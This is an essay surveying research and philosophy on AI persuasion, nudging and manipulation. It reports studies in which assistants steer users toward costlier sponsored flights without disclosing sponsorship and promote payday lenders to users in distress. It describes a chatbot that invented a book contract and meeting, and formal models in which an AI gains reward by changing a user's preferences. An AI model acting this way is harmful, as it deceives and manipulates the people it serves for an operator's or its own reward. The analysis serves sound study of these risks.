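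Much of the recent research on AI influence tests open argument rather than nudging. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, for example, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) asked people to rate their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, before and after a text conversation with a persuader. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. Compared with a chat about a neutral topic, AI persuaders moved people by about 13 points, elite debaters by 8.3, and randomly chosen members of the public by 4.7. The debaters did worse than the AI even though they included four world champions, had helped choose the topics, and had done about eight hours of paid research.

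Some of the debaters then spent eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place, but they did not become significantly more persuasive. When the researchers made the AI write as briefly and as slowly as the debaters, however, its advantage over them disappeared. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation, and the restricted one about 12. Across the groups of persuaders, the total number of claims predicted how much people's views shifted better than the number of accurate claims did.

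Hackenburg and colleagues also compared AI with professional canvassers raising money for Save the Children. Participants could give away any part of a £1 bonus. The AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence over the control group, and the canvassers raised it by about 7. Most of these effects faded. After five to ten months, the AI's effect on political attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, while the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision four and a half months later.

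The finding about claims makes it less certain that these experiments show rational persuasion, even though the persuader gives reasons that the other person can question. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and the researchers cannot tell why making more claims worked better. Each claim may have added some weight, or a longer list may have been more likely to include the one argument that a given person cared about. People may also have treated the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case. If so, the AI was partly steering them by how much it said, and a person could be moved this way without weighing any of the reasons.

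Earlier research found AI only about as persuasive as people. Schneier on Security's *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* (2026) cites two meta-analyses with this result, one of 121 randomised trials and one of eight studies. Hackenburg and colleagues' AI only matched the debaters when it was restricted. One possible explanation for the differing results is that an AI has little advantage unless it can write quickly and at length.

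This evidence doesn't show whether steering is stronger than argument, since a shift in opinion and a change in what someone buys are not measured on the same scale. None of these trials tests a full hypernudge, which would adapt to the same person for months, so its strength is still mostly inferred.

### When an agent chooses for someone

People can also let an AI agent shop or book for them. The website's choice architecture then acts on the agent, so a nudge the user never sees can still determine what the agent buys or books.

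In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026) sent 3,600 agents, built on six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, to a simulated grocery shop. Each agent had to choose between two products in each of six categories. Some agents saw one product already selected, while others saw one labelled as having the highest customer satisfaction.

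Both nudges, a preselected product and a customer satisfaction label, worked on the agents, and more reasoning did not make them more resistant overall. Kaltenpoth, Bösch and colleagues (2026) report in *Nudging Decision Models* that setting the models to reason at length reduced the share that kept the preselected product from 92% to 86%, but raised the share that followed the label from 96% to 98%. The second change is not obviously a mistake, because a true satisfaction label is a reason to buy a product, and a careful shopper with no other information might follow it too. Preselection is a better test of susceptibility because it gives no information about quality.

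Kaltenpoth and colleagues ran a similar experiment on three *decision models*, which pick from a set of options without writing any text and are much faster and cheaper. These models kept the preselected product in 97.5% to 99.9% of choices. Without a nudge, they chose the same target products 47% to 49% of the time. Each product in a pair was the target in half of the runs, so this figure would be close to 50% even if a model always preferred the same product. It therefore doesn't show that the models were choosing almost at random, as the researchers conclude. The experiment can't show whether the default broke ties or overrode real preferences, though the models kept it so often that any preferences could have had little effect. It also didn't test what happens when a user has told the agent what they want.

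Frey and Ethayarajh cite experiments from 2025 and 2026 by Cherep and colleagues in which language-model agents were more susceptible than people to choice architecture designed for people. Frey and Ethayarajh's own data on Etsy suggest that sellers could gain from this. Listings with more information that helps predict an AI's choices also had more reviews, a rough sign of higher sales, but only after the release of ChatGPT.

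The company that runs an agent can also put pressure on it. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), from Princeton and the University of Washington, tested 23 models as assistants on a flight-booking site. The operator's instructions encouraged the assistant to favour sponsoring airlines but did not require it to. When a user asked for a flight, the assistant had two to choose from, and the sponsored one was nearly twice as expensive. Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. The rate was 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast, 50% for GPT-5.1 and 28% for Claude 4.5 Opus.

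In another experiment, the user asked to book a specific unsponsored flight, and GPT-5.1 brought up a sponsored alternative 88% of the time. When models did this, they failed to disclose the sponsorship 65% of the time on average, and some described the sponsored flight in much more favourable terms. The models steered people only by selection, framing and omission, and the researchers found no false statements about any flight's price, length or stopovers.

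This differs somewhat from the weakness of keeping a preselected product, because an operator had told the models what it wanted, and a human sales assistant would often go along with a similar request. The experiments show more about whom the models favor when the operator and the user want different things than about how gullible the models are.

Wu and colleagues represent this conflict with a simple model. The log-odds that an assistant recommends the sponsored flight are

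α + β(*c*ₙ − *c*ₛ)/*w* + γ*rc*ₛ

where *c*ₛ and *c*ₙ are the prices of the sponsored and unsponsored flights, *w* is the user's wealth and *r* is the company's commission rate. The term α is the assistant's general leaning towards the sponsored flight, β is its sensitivity to the cost for the user, and γ is its sensitivity to the company's commission. If the flights cost $1,350 and $600, β is multiplied by −1.5 for a user with $500, but by only −0.00375 for a user with $200,000. An assistant that cares about cost in this sense will protect the poor user and hardly protect the rich one at all.

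*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated a test of sponsored flight recommendations on GPT-3.5 Turbo. The model recommended the sponsored flight, which was more expensive, 10% to 15% of the time to users with $500 and about 90% of the time to users with $200,000. The commission rate made almost no difference. In effect, the model steered people towards the expensive flight when they could afford it, although the cheaper one would have served them just as well.

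The exact rates are uncertain. Maier and colleagues used AI judges to classify the answers, and the average rate for ten open models was 47%, 65% or 71%, depending on the judge. Their rate for GPT-4o was 45%, compared with roughly 71% implied by the original study, perhaps because OpenAI had updated the model between the studies. But the general pattern was the same in a mostly different set of models.

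The paper also reports a simple defence. When the user asked the assistant to list every flight in a neutral comparison table and then pick the cheapest acceptable one, the ten open models' average rate fell from 46.9% to 1.0%. The paper's title attributes the defence to the table, but the request also told the assistant how to choose. A prompt that only told it to pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule reduced the rate to 2.4% without a table. Most of the protection may therefore have come from users saying exactly what they wanted.

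People who ask for advice often can't protect themselves by telling the assistant to pick the cheapest acceptable option. In a further test, a user described being in financial distress, and the assistant had instructions to promote payday lenders. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o promoted the loans in all 200 trials, and the ten open models did so in 958 of 1,000. The scoring counted any mention of the lenders, including warnings, but a check of 30 replies suggested that this inflated the figures by less than 2%. Asking for the cheapest acceptable loan wouldn't reliably protect this user, because the best answer may be not to borrow from any of the lenders.

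## Who decides what makes a person better off

An assistant that ignored the payday lender's instructions would still need some idea of what was good for the borrower. Thaler and Sunstein propose the *as judged by themselves* test, under which a good nudge makes choosers better off by their own standards. Sunstein (2017), in *'Better Off, As Judged By Themselves'*, calls people's own judgements the "lodestar", but then says that the lodestar is welfare and that people's judgements are a good but imperfect guide to it. The two claims lead to different decisions when a planner thinks someone is wrong about their own welfare. The economist Robert Sugden, in a reply also titled *'Better off, as judged by themselves'* (2017), suggests keeping people's own judgements as the rule and treating the claim about welfare as a reason for having that rule.

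Even then, the rule could refer to what people want now, what they will approve of afterwards, or what they would want if they were informed and free of bias.

### What people want now

Sunstein's easiest cases concern people who already know what they want. In one, Luke has heart disease and wants to take his medicine but sometimes forgets, so his doctor texts him reminders. He is glad to get them, and Sugden accepts that the test works well for people like him. An AI that helped only in such cases could still do a lot of good.

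But many people have no settled view for an assistant to follow. In another of Sunstein's examples, a default puts Mary in a Bronze health plan, which is cheap but covers less. She likes it and doesn't want to switch. If the default had been the more generous and expensive Gold plan, she would have liked that and stayed in it too. Her preference comes from the default, so no one can use it to decide which default to set.

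Current wants are also hard to identify when someone uses an assistant for a long time. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (Ji, 2026) retells the case of a security guard in Guangdong who wrote poems and shared them with a chatbot. Over several months, the chatbot praised his work, claimed to have negotiated a 100,000-yuan advance, and sent him to a meeting it had invented. He wanted the contract enough to prepare carefully for the meeting, but the chatbot had probably helped to create that desire. The lying makes this case easy to condemn, but honest encouragement could have changed what he wanted just as much. An AI told to serve his current wants would need to determine whether that meant his wants before or after the praise.

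### What people would want if informed and unbiased

Thaler and Sunstein often judge what makes people better off by the choices they would make with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, call this approach *preference purification*, a term from the philosopher Daniel Hausman. The analyst treats inconsistent choices as mistakes and works out what the person would have chosen without them.

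Infante and colleagues object that this assumes an inner rational agent, with complete and consistent preferences, trapped inside a psychological shell that distorts them. Psychologists can explain the distortions, but nobody has explained how the inner agent reasons or why its preferences would be consistent.

An experiment illustrates the problem. Some students chose between a coffee mug and various sums of money, while others were given the mug first and then asked at what prices they would sell it back. Everyone went home with either a mug or money, but the median value was $3.12 among the choosers and $7.12 among the sellers. Already having a mug hardly seems a good reason to value it at more than twice as much, but that doesn't show whether the sellers' value is too high or the choosers' is too low.

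Infante and colleagues then imagine Joe, who takes whichever of cake and fruit is at the front of the cafeteria counter, and SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but none of his imperfections. SuperReasoner has read everything, reasons like Einstein and has perfect self-control. He knows what the fruit would do for his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. If none of this settles which is better overall, he makes no error in reasoning by taking whichever is at the front. So even a perfect reasoner may have no preference that the cafeteria director could follow.

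People can still make mistakes, even if this argument is right. Infante and colleagues think it is reasonable to call it a mistake when a customer buys energy from one supplier while another sells the same energy for less. The suppliers can be ranked by price whatever anyone's tastes are, but there is no similar way to rank cake and fruit.

Sunstein replies that people often do have preferences that ignorance or bias stops them from satisfying. Where a nudge affects only uninformed or biased people, a planner can look at what informed, unbiased people choose. Where people have no prior preference, he accepts that planners must ask about welfare directly. The test of whether people are better off by their own judgement still rules out some nudges, such as one towards a salad that customers dislike. This is a good defence of ordinary reminders and labels, but it gives up the test where people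 have no prior preference, because it relies on the planner's inquiry into their welfare instead of their own judgement.

*The Econ within or the Econ above* defends purification without assuming an inner agent. It appeals to structural rationality, which roughly means that a person's attitudes fit together, rather than to a process of reasoning. That may answer the complaint about psychology. But a student could become consistent by valuing the mug at either $3.12 or $7.12 in both situations, so consistency alone doesn't identify the true value.

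The economists Mario Rizzo and Glen Whitman raise the different objection that planners couldn't find people's true preferences even if such preferences existed. A planner would have to know how strong each person's biases are, how the biases interact, and how far people already correct for them. Suppose a woman eats too much at parties and therefore keeps no sweets at home. A planner who saw only the parties would correct for overeating that she already makes up for at home. Sunstein, who counts Rizzo among the "antipaternalists", describes a related view that people who seem to have present bias may simply like brownies and fudge.

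An AI with far more data could answer part of this objection. After a few years it would know about the woman's empty cupboards, and it might predict quite well what she would choose after reading the relevant facts. But it would still need to decide which of her choices to count as biased. In a field experiment that Infante and colleagues describe, workers picked free snacks for delivery a week later, and were more likely to pick unhealthy ones if they chose in the late afternoon, when most were presumably hungrier. An AI could measure this effect precisely for each worker, but to correct for it, the AI would have to assume that people choose better when they are full. Someone could reasonably assume the opposite, since a hungry person may better predict what she will want when she is next hungry.

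Infante and colleagues also discuss a statistical version of purification, designed for cases such as a doctor choosing a treatment for an unconscious patient. The patient once answered a survey about risky treatments, but her answers were inconsistent. The doctor fits a model that includes *loss aversion*, the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains, and then resets that weight to the value that standard decision theory treats as unbiased. More data would improve the estimate, but the correction comes from the theory and not from the patient. If she thinks that losing her sight would be worse than gaining it would be good, the method treats one of her values as an error. An AI that did this for millions of people would hide a value judgement inside what looked like a measurement. (McCord's worry that a choice engine would define the ideal chooser, which comes up later, is closely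 related.)

The way people are asked what they want can also change their answers. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) studied how to collect the human feedback used to train AI. Participants compared possible paths for a vehicle, and changing the wording of the question shifted their preferences, in one case in a direction the researchers hadn't intended.

An assistant could instead help people reflect, so that it wouldn't have to predict what they would conclude. Binder and Lades (2014), in *Autonomy-enhancing paternalism*, describe some nudges as adding a second bias that cancels the first. The person then buys the right amount of junk food but reasons no better than before. Binder and Lades prefer measures that reduce the original bias, such as simpler information or a cooling-off period. The informed judgement would then be the person's own, but reaching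 it takes time, and many people use an assistant to save time.

### How steering can create its own approval

Approval after the fact avoids some of these difficulties because a real person gives it. Sunstein describes Jonathan, who used to enjoy talking on his phone while driving. Vivid warnings made him stop, and now he can't imagine why anyone would do it. Few people would object to this nudge, but his approval isn't what makes it good.

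Suppose Elena gives career a weight of 0.7 and leisure 0.3. She is choosing between a demanding job, which scores 10 for career and 2 for leisure, and a quieter life, which scores 4 and 9. By her weights, the demanding job is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 = 7.6, and the quieter life is worth 5.5. Over the next year, her assistant keeps showing her stories about burnout and her friends' holidays, until her weights are 0.4 for career and 0.6 for leisure.

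| | Elena's weights before steering | Elena's weights after steering |
|---|---|---|
| Demanding job (career 10, leisure 2) | 7.6 | 5.2 |
| Quieter life (career 4, leisure 9) | 5.5 | 7.0 |

Elena chooses the quieter life and sincerely says the assistant made her better off. But she would also have approved if it had left her weights unchanged and helped her into the demanding job, so her approval can't show that the steering was good for her. The assistant also changed her more than it needed to. It lowered her weight on career from 0.7 to 0.4, but the quieter life scores higher as soon as that weight falls below 7/13 (about 0.54), so just over half the change would have been enough.

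If the assistant's only goal were a high final score from Elena, it would do best to steer her towards a third set of weights in which only her career counts, because the demanding job would then score 10. This assumes that scores under different weights are comparable, which is debatable, but maximising satisfaction ratings relies on the same assumption.

Sugden adds that approval may not last. In one of Sunstein's cases, a doctor stresses what Thomas stands to lose without an operation, and Thomas happily agrees to have it. Sugden imagines that just before surgery, Thomas reads a medical website that stresses the risks and wishes he had refused. This is a good reply about a single nudge, but an assistant that Thomas consulted every day could keep him from seeing such a website. His approval might then last only because the assistant kept steering him.

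Sunstein acknowledges the danger, citing the end of Orwell's *1984*, where the hero comes to love Big Brother. He still thinks people's approval is highly relevant to their subjective welfare. This is true, but mainly because disapproval suggests that something went wrong. Approval is much weaker evidence that the steering was good, especially when the steering was meant to change what people value.

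### Preferences that an AI can change

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, treat the problem formally. In the standard model of an AI's decisions, a *reward function* scores what happens at each step, and the AI looks for the policy with the highest expected total. Carroll and colleagues let the reward function vary with the person's cognitive state θ, which covers preferences, beliefs and emotions. If the AI takes action *a* in situation *s*, the probabilities of the next situation and of the person's next cognitive state are given by

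*T*(*s*′, θ′ | *s*, θ, *a*)

and the person scores the step as *R*θ(*s*, *a*, *s*′). The AI's action can therefore change both the world and the standard by which the person judges it. If no policy is best by every reward function the person could come to have, someone must decide which ones count.

In one example, Bob would rather never see conspiracy theories, but would want to see them all the time if he came to believe them. The first exposure scores −100 by his original preferences, but it makes him a believer, so each later exposure scores +100 by his new ones. A system that adds up these scores as they occur will therefore get a higher total by converting him, as long as it plans at least three steps ahead.

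Scoring everything by Bob's original preferences would prevent this, but it would also block good changes. If Bob had believed in conspiracies from the start, the system would try to keep him believing in them. This approach also doesn't always stop the AI from changing people. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. Once he was a poet, he would hate the life. An assistant that followed his original preferences would push him into poetry and keep him there.

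Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find problems with them all.

| Objective | What the AI tries to maximise | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Each step's score by the person's preferences at that step | It pays to change people who will then give higher scores |
| Final reward | The whole course of events, scored by the person's last preferences | It ignores any earlier objections to the change |
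| Initial reward | The whole course of events, scored by the person's first preferences | It locks people in, and may still change them |
| Natural shifts | Scores by the preferences people would have had without the AI | It gives up on improving those preferences, and may still change people |
| Constrained real-time reward | Real-time scores, while preferences develop as they would have without the AI | It blocks helpful influence and may leave the AI little to do |
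| Myopic reward | The next step only | It makes the AI less capable and can still favour clickbait |
| Privileged reward | Scores by one "correct" set of preferences | Someone has to decide which set is correct |
| ParetoUD | An efficient policy that is no worse than inaction by any of the person's possible preferences | Often only inaction qualifies |

Carroll and colleagues say that the usual way of training chatbots on human ratings resembles the final-reward objective, because people rate an answer after it has affected them.

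ParetoUD, which Carroll and colleagues propose themselves, is the most cautious objective in the table. Suppose that without her assistant, Elena would end up in a life that scores 6 for career and 5 for leisure, which is worth 5.7 by her old weights and 5.4 by her new ones. The demanding job is better than this life by her old weights but worse by her new ones, and the quieter life is the reverse. If these are the only weights she could have, ParetoUD forbids the assistant to help her into either. It would allow a life that scored 7 and 6, which is better than inaction by both sets of weights, but the assistant might not be able to find one. ParetoUD would forbid helping her into the quieter life even if she had changed her mind after careful thought about her health.

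The mathematics alone can't distinguish corruption from education. Carroll and colleagues note that the influence can look desirable if the same numbers are given a different story, such as Bob hating exercise at first and later loving it. Their examples are very simple, so they prove that each objective can fail but don't show how often it would. But the model assumes that the AI already knows the person's possible preferences and how they change, so, like SuperReasoner, it suggests that part of the problem would remain even if the AI knew everything about its users.

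Later work has looked for limits on influence instead of a perfect objective. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue that AI developers should regulate how systems affect preferences over time. They distinguish momentary wants, practical goals, identity and values, and ask that changes in values be coherent, well informed, protected from manipulation and endorsed on reflection. These distinctions are useful because changing what someone wants for breakfast is less serious than changing her values. But relying on endorsement brings back the earlier problem, because Elena may endorse her new weights however long she reflects. Limiting the rate of change wouldn't solve it either. At 0.05 a year, the assistant could still move her weight from 0.7 to 0.4 in six years.

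*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) extends the question from one user to a population. This complicates any objective that refers to what people would have wanted without the AI. Elena's values, for example, depend partly on her colleagues, whose own assistants may have been steering them for years.

### A smoker, a parent and a convert

Ted smokes, wishes he had never started, and can't quit. Graphic images on cigarette packets upset him so much that he stops, and he is glad. He had wanted both to smoke and to quit. Sunstein and Sugden agree that the nudge passes the test. Ted's later approval and his informed preferences presumably support the nudge too.

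Sunstein and Sugden disagree about how many people are like Ted. Sunstein asked about 200 people online whether they had any issue of self-control, and 70% said they did. Sugden objects that this sets the bar very low, and that the question began by saying that many people believe they have such an issue, which is itself a nudge. He would rather see how many people use tools that restrain them. At one British betting firm with 2.7 million online users, a "panic button" locked about 3,000 accounts a week. That is roughly one user in 900, but the figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many users gamble more than they want to. An assistant can ask a smoker whether he wants to quit, instead of having to infer it from his behaviour.

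Deciding whether to have a first child is harder. Ji draws on the philosopher L. A. Paul, who argues that some experiences are transformative: people can't know beforehand what they are like, and may value different things afterward. A woman without children therefore can't be fully informed when she decides. An AI might tell her that 85% of similar women who had children are glad they did. Ji warns that such predictions can make a future look more settled than it is. The figure would still be useful, but not if 85% of similar women without children were also glad of their choice. Even a large difference would only show which choice was likely to leave her more satisfied later. Derek, who wants to be a poet even if it makes him unhappy, would not accept satisfaction as the right standard.

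Suppose a man with no interest in religion becomes devout after a year of reading what his assistant recommends. He would have refused this change at the start, but now he thinks it is the best thing that ever happened to him. Asking what he would want if he were fully informed doesn't settle whether he is better off, because believers and atheists disagree about what the facts are.

It seems more useful to ask how he changed. Ji borrows a distinction from the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit between three kinds of change. A person *opts* when he faces a life-changing step and makes it his own, *converts* when his values change in a way that overrides his agency, and *drifts* when he gets there through inertia. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) similarly suggests that an AI should follow changes in a person's moral preferences that reflect well-formed views, but may have reason to ignore a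 change if the person hadn't considered all the information. If the man also read the critics and argued with his friends, his faith seems to be his own. It seems much less so if the assistant learned that he was lonely on Sundays and sent him stories of happy believers on those days, though he could be just as devout and grateful.

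## When guidance becomes manipulation

An assistant that learns when a man is lonely and sends him stories of happy believers on those days hasn't lied to him or threatened him, but many people would say it manipulated him. *Manipulation* is influence that is neither coercion nor rational persuasion and that people generally think wrongs its target. Philosophers disagree about the exact definition, which matters for a well-meaning AI because the same help can be manipulation under one definition and ordinary kindness under another.

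Four invented cases make the definitions easier to compare. Ruth, who is sixty and has high blood pressure, uses an assistant whose goal is her wellbeing.

1. *Disclosed default.* The assistant books her a yearly check-up unless she cancels. It tells her so, and explains that people tend to put check-ups off.
2. *Quiet ranking.* When Ruth asks what she could do on Saturday, it lists first whatever it predicts she will be glad of on Sunday. It doesn't mention this, and she assumes the order reflects what she asked for.
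3. *Selective answer.* Ruth asks about a drug her doctor has recommended. The assistant tells her accurately how far it lowers the risk of a stroke, but leaves out a common side effect, a dry cough, that might put her off.
4. *Strategic warmth.* The assistant talks to her warmly because people follow advice more often when it comes in a warm voice.

Suppose that Ruth follows the assistant's lead every time and is better off for it.

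### Bypassing or subverting reason

If manipulation is the opposite of rational persuasion, it is natural to define it as influence that bypasses a person's reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), a survey that the philosopher Robert Noggle revised in March 2026, considers several versions of this definition. In the strictest version, manipulation produces behaviour without any input from deliberation. The clearest example is subliminal advertising as people imagine it, in which a message too brief to notice makes viewers want a Coke, though real subliminal advertising probably has no such effect. But most people also count nagging a friend or making them feel guilty as manipulation, and both leave the friend thinking about what to do. The strict version therefore excludes them, along with all four of Ruth's cases.

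A looser version counts any non-rational influence on a decision as manipulation. This includes the guilt trip, but also a graphic film about texting at the wheel and a clean shirt at a job interview, since one smart outfit is weak evidence of what a candidate is usually like. It also gives strange results for Ruth. The default works partly through inertia, the ranking through position and the warmth through feeling, so all three count as manipulation, but the selective answer doesn't, because it gives her a true fact to reason about.

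Massimo Renzo's version handles that case better. He holds that manipulators use a person's reason rather than bypass it. They intentionally interfere with her efforts to respond to her reasons, so that she does either the wrong thing or the right thing for the wrong reason. The assistant relies on Ruth's ability to weigh the drug's advantages against its drawbacks, but removes one of the drawbacks from her consideration. Even if she is right to take the drug, she bases her decision on a false picture of it.

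It is hard to say which reasons matter. If only the facts about Ruth's health do, the assistant has arguably helped her respond to them, but if everything she would have wanted to weigh matters, it has hindered her. A theory can't settle cases in which someone means well unless it specifies which reasons count.

### Trickery and pressure

In 1996 Noggle proposed a definition of manipulation based on ideals for mental states: a belief should be true, attention should go to what matters for the choice, and an emotion should suit the situation. Manipulation is "the attempt to get someone's beliefs, desires, or emotions to violate these norms", a definition that does not mention reason. The best example is Iago, who gives Othello false beliefs, but also suspicions and a jealousy that nothing in Desdemona's behaviour warrants.

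On this account, the selective answer can count as manipulative even though every sentence in it is true, because the ideals cover attention. Sunstein, in *Manipulation*, asks readers to judge a similar case, in which a property company encourages tenants to focus on the monthly rent and not on the very high costs of electricity, water and repairs. The strategic warmth is harder to classify. If it makes Ruth trust the assistant more than its record deserves, her trust is faulty, but if the advice is as good as the warmth makes it feel, nothing in her mind falls short of any ideal.

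Supporters of the trickery account disagree about whose standard determines whether a mental state is faulty. In Noggle's early version, a mental state counts as faulty if the influencer regards it as faulty. Others use an objective standard. Suppose the assistant had left out the cough because it wrongly estimated that side effects don't matter to Ruth. It would not have tricked her by its own standard, but by an objective standard she may still be the victim of a trick. An AI's "own standard" is also an unclear notion, which is one reason to prefer the objective version here.

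A teenager who nags his parents for a new phone is a counterexample to either version, because he induces no false beliefs and hides nothing. Cases like his have led some philosophers to treat manipulation as pressure that falls short of coercion. Faden, Beauchamp and King describe a doctor who makes clear that she will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient, intimidated but not convinced, agrees in order to stay on good terms with her. None of the four cases involves pressure as described, although the assistant's warmth would come close if Ruth began to follow its advice so as not to disappoint it.

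Most people who defend the pressure account think it covers only some manipulation, so they must explain what pressure has in common with trickery. Noggle answers, in a 2025 book, that both work by inducing a mistake. Trickery induces a faulty mental state, and pressure induces an *akratic* choice, one that goes against the person's better judgement. But a parent who buys the phone to get a quiet house may have judged correctly that the quiet is worth the money. He seems to have been the target of manipulation without making any mistake.

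### Hidden influence

Worries about technology have made a different account popular. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019) defines online manipulation as the use of information technology to influence someone's decisions covertly, by "targeting and exploiting their decision-making vulnerabilities". An influence is covert in their sense if the person isn't conscious of it and couldn't easily become conscious of it by trying.

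A 2012 Facebook experiment, which Sunstein describes at the start of his book, fits this well. For a week, the company altered the feeds of 689,003 users. People who saw fewer positive posts wrote fewer of them, and the same was true of negative posts. A user could not have discovered the change by examining her own feed. Ruth's ranking is similar, since it relies on her tendency to choose from the top of a list, and nothing on the screen shows how the assistant ordered it. The default does not fit because the assistant discloses it.

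In *(Online) Manipulation*, Klenk argues that manipulation is often perfectly open. In one of his examples, Zaire, an online marketer and expert on targeted advertising, sees more and more advertisements for baby products as her thirtieth birthday approaches. She knows exactly why and does her best to ignore them, but she begins to doubt her decision not to have children. In another example, which Klenk takes from Anne Barnhill, a father tells his daughter that her parents will be "sick with fear" if she goes to New York. She may know what he is doing, but she comes to feel so guilty that she cancels the trip.

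Klenk also objects that, on the hidden-influence account, a car salesman's attempt to play on a buyer's pride stops being manipulation as soon as the buyer sees through it. He thinks whether an act is manipulative should depend on what the manipulator does, not on how alert the victim is. This objection is weaker than his examples. A lie doesn't deceive a person who sees through it, but that is no reason to doubt that deception involves false belief, and the liar is still at fault for trying. Zaire's case is more damaging to the account, because the advertising affects her even though she sees through it.

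Her case has an uncomfortable consequence for AI. If people can recognise a technique and still be unable to shrug it off, then telling them about it will not always stop it from being manipulation. (How often people do notice an AI's influence is an empirical question, which comes up later.)

### Failing to engage reflection

Sunstein's account of manipulation centers on reflection rather than secrecy. *Fifty shades of manipulation* calls a statement or action manipulative when it fails to "sufficiently engage or appeal to people's capacity for reflective and deliberative choice". *Defining Manipulation* (2025) describes manipulation as influence that "does not respect its victim's capacity for reflective and deliberative choice". Sunstein presents the latter as one useful understanding among several, and doubts that a single definition can cover everything.

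The best case is probably another of the examples he asks readers to judge, a campaign advertisement that sets ugly photographs of an opponent to terrifying music while an announcer reads accurate quotations out of context. Viewers could confirm that every quotation is genuine, but the advertisement frightens them instead of giving them anything to think about.

The change of wording matters for defaults. A default that works through inertia barely engages Ruth's reflection, so it looks manipulative by the earlier definition. But it can respect her capacity to reflect, as long as the assistant tells her about it and she can easily refuse. The newer wording therefore seems more useful for defending nudges. It is also vaguer, because people who disagree about a nudge are likely to disagree about whether it shows respect.

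Klenk objects that many harmless forms of influence involve no attempt to engage deliberation. People often have good reasons for thoughts and feelings that they never reflect on, and someone who cheers up a friend with a joke has not manipulated her. The word "sufficiently" in Sunstein's definition lets him exclude such cases, but the definition then depends mostly on that word, and readers have to decide for themselves how much reflection a given choice deserves. Choosing a film presumably needs less reflection than choosing a drug.

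### Indifference to reasons

Klenk's own account concerns how the manipulator picks a method. Someone manipulates another person, on his definition, if and only if

- they aim for that person to do, think or feel something by means of some method, and
- they disregard whether the method reveals to the person any reasons there are to do, think or feel it.

Klenk's best example, borrowed from Moti Gorin, is a politician who gives voters sound arguments only because she has calculated that they will win her the election. She would use slander if it worked better. No other account in this section easily explains why this is manipulation, since she hides no facts, tells no lies and engages her voters' reason. Klenk originally called manipulation "careless" influence, but prefers "indifferent" in *Rethinking Manipulation* (2024), because a schemer may plan with great care while caring only about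 what works.

This account is also the hardest on benevolent steering. Klenk says that parents and paternalist choice architects who care whether people have good reasons to do something still manipulate them if they choose their methods without regard to whether those methods reveal the reasons. By this standard, the strategic warmth is clearly manipulation. So is the selective answer, even though it reveals one good reason to take the drug, because the assistant selected the facts for their effect. The disclosed default probably counts too. The assistant gives Ruth a reason for it, but if it chose a default because people rarely cancel, it didn't choose that method to reveal the reason.

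The definition seems too broad. A nurse who dims the lights so that a patient will fall asleep wants him to do something, and she chooses her method without considering whether it shows him a reason to sleep. Klenk could accept that this is manipulation, since he doesn't treat manipulation as wrong in itself and suspects it is often permissible. But then calling an AI manipulative no longer identifies what worried people about it, and the important question becomes which manipulation is wrong.

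### The four cases compared

| Account | Disclosed default | Quiet ranking | Selective answer | Strategic warmth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bypassing deliberation entirely | No | No | No | No |
| Any non-rational influence | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Subverting reasoning (Renzo) | No | Unclear | Yes | Unclear |
| Trickery (Noggle, 1996) | No | Yes, if it relies on Ruth misreading the order | Yes | Yes, if she comes to trust it too much |
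| Pressure | No | No | No | Only if it makes refusing hard |
| Hidden influence (Susser and colleagues) | No | Yes | Yes | Unclear: the tone is open but its purpose is not |
| Reflection (Sunstein) | Yes on the older wording, no on the newer | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
| Indifference (Klenk) | Probably | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The selective answer looks the most like ordinary advice, yet most of the accounts condemn it. The objection must be to how the assistant chose its facts about the drug, since every answer leaves something out. It chose them by which way they would push Ruth. An honest adviser with two minutes to spare would also mention only a few facts, but she would choose them by how much they ought to matter to Ruth's decision. The two methods might produce the same answer for a patient who didn't mind coughing.

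Disclosure would make the ranking harder to call manipulative. If the assistant wrote "I've put first what I think you'll be glad of tomorrow", Ruth could ask for a different order, and the objections from trickery and hidden influence would largely disappear. Disclosure would help less with the warmth, because she could know why the assistant sounds so kind and still find it harder to ignore, much as Zaire did with the advertisements. Yet few people would object to a doctor who is warm partly because her patients then take their pills. The difference may be that patients assume their doctor would be kind to them anyway.

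Some philosophers conclude that no definition of manipulation will fit. Shlomo Cohen (2025) thinks it is a matter of degree, depending on features such as whether the influence is hidden, exploits weaknesses or treats its target like a mechanism. He counts even small efforts to put an insecure person at ease as manipulation, and infers that manipulation is "not even typically bad". Barnhill suggests that in practical ethics it is often better to identify the feature of an influence that prompted the complaint and ask whether that feature is objectionable. This approach seems right for AI systems, because a developer can test for a specific fault. "The assistant left out the side effect to get the user to agree" is therefore a more useful criticism than "the assistant is manipulative".

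### Whether a good aim removes the wrong

The assistant did all this for Ruth's sake. If manipulation were wrong only because it harms people, manipulation that helps them would not be wrong. Few if any philosophers hold this view. If proof that people benefited could settle the argument over nudges, that argument would have ended long ago.

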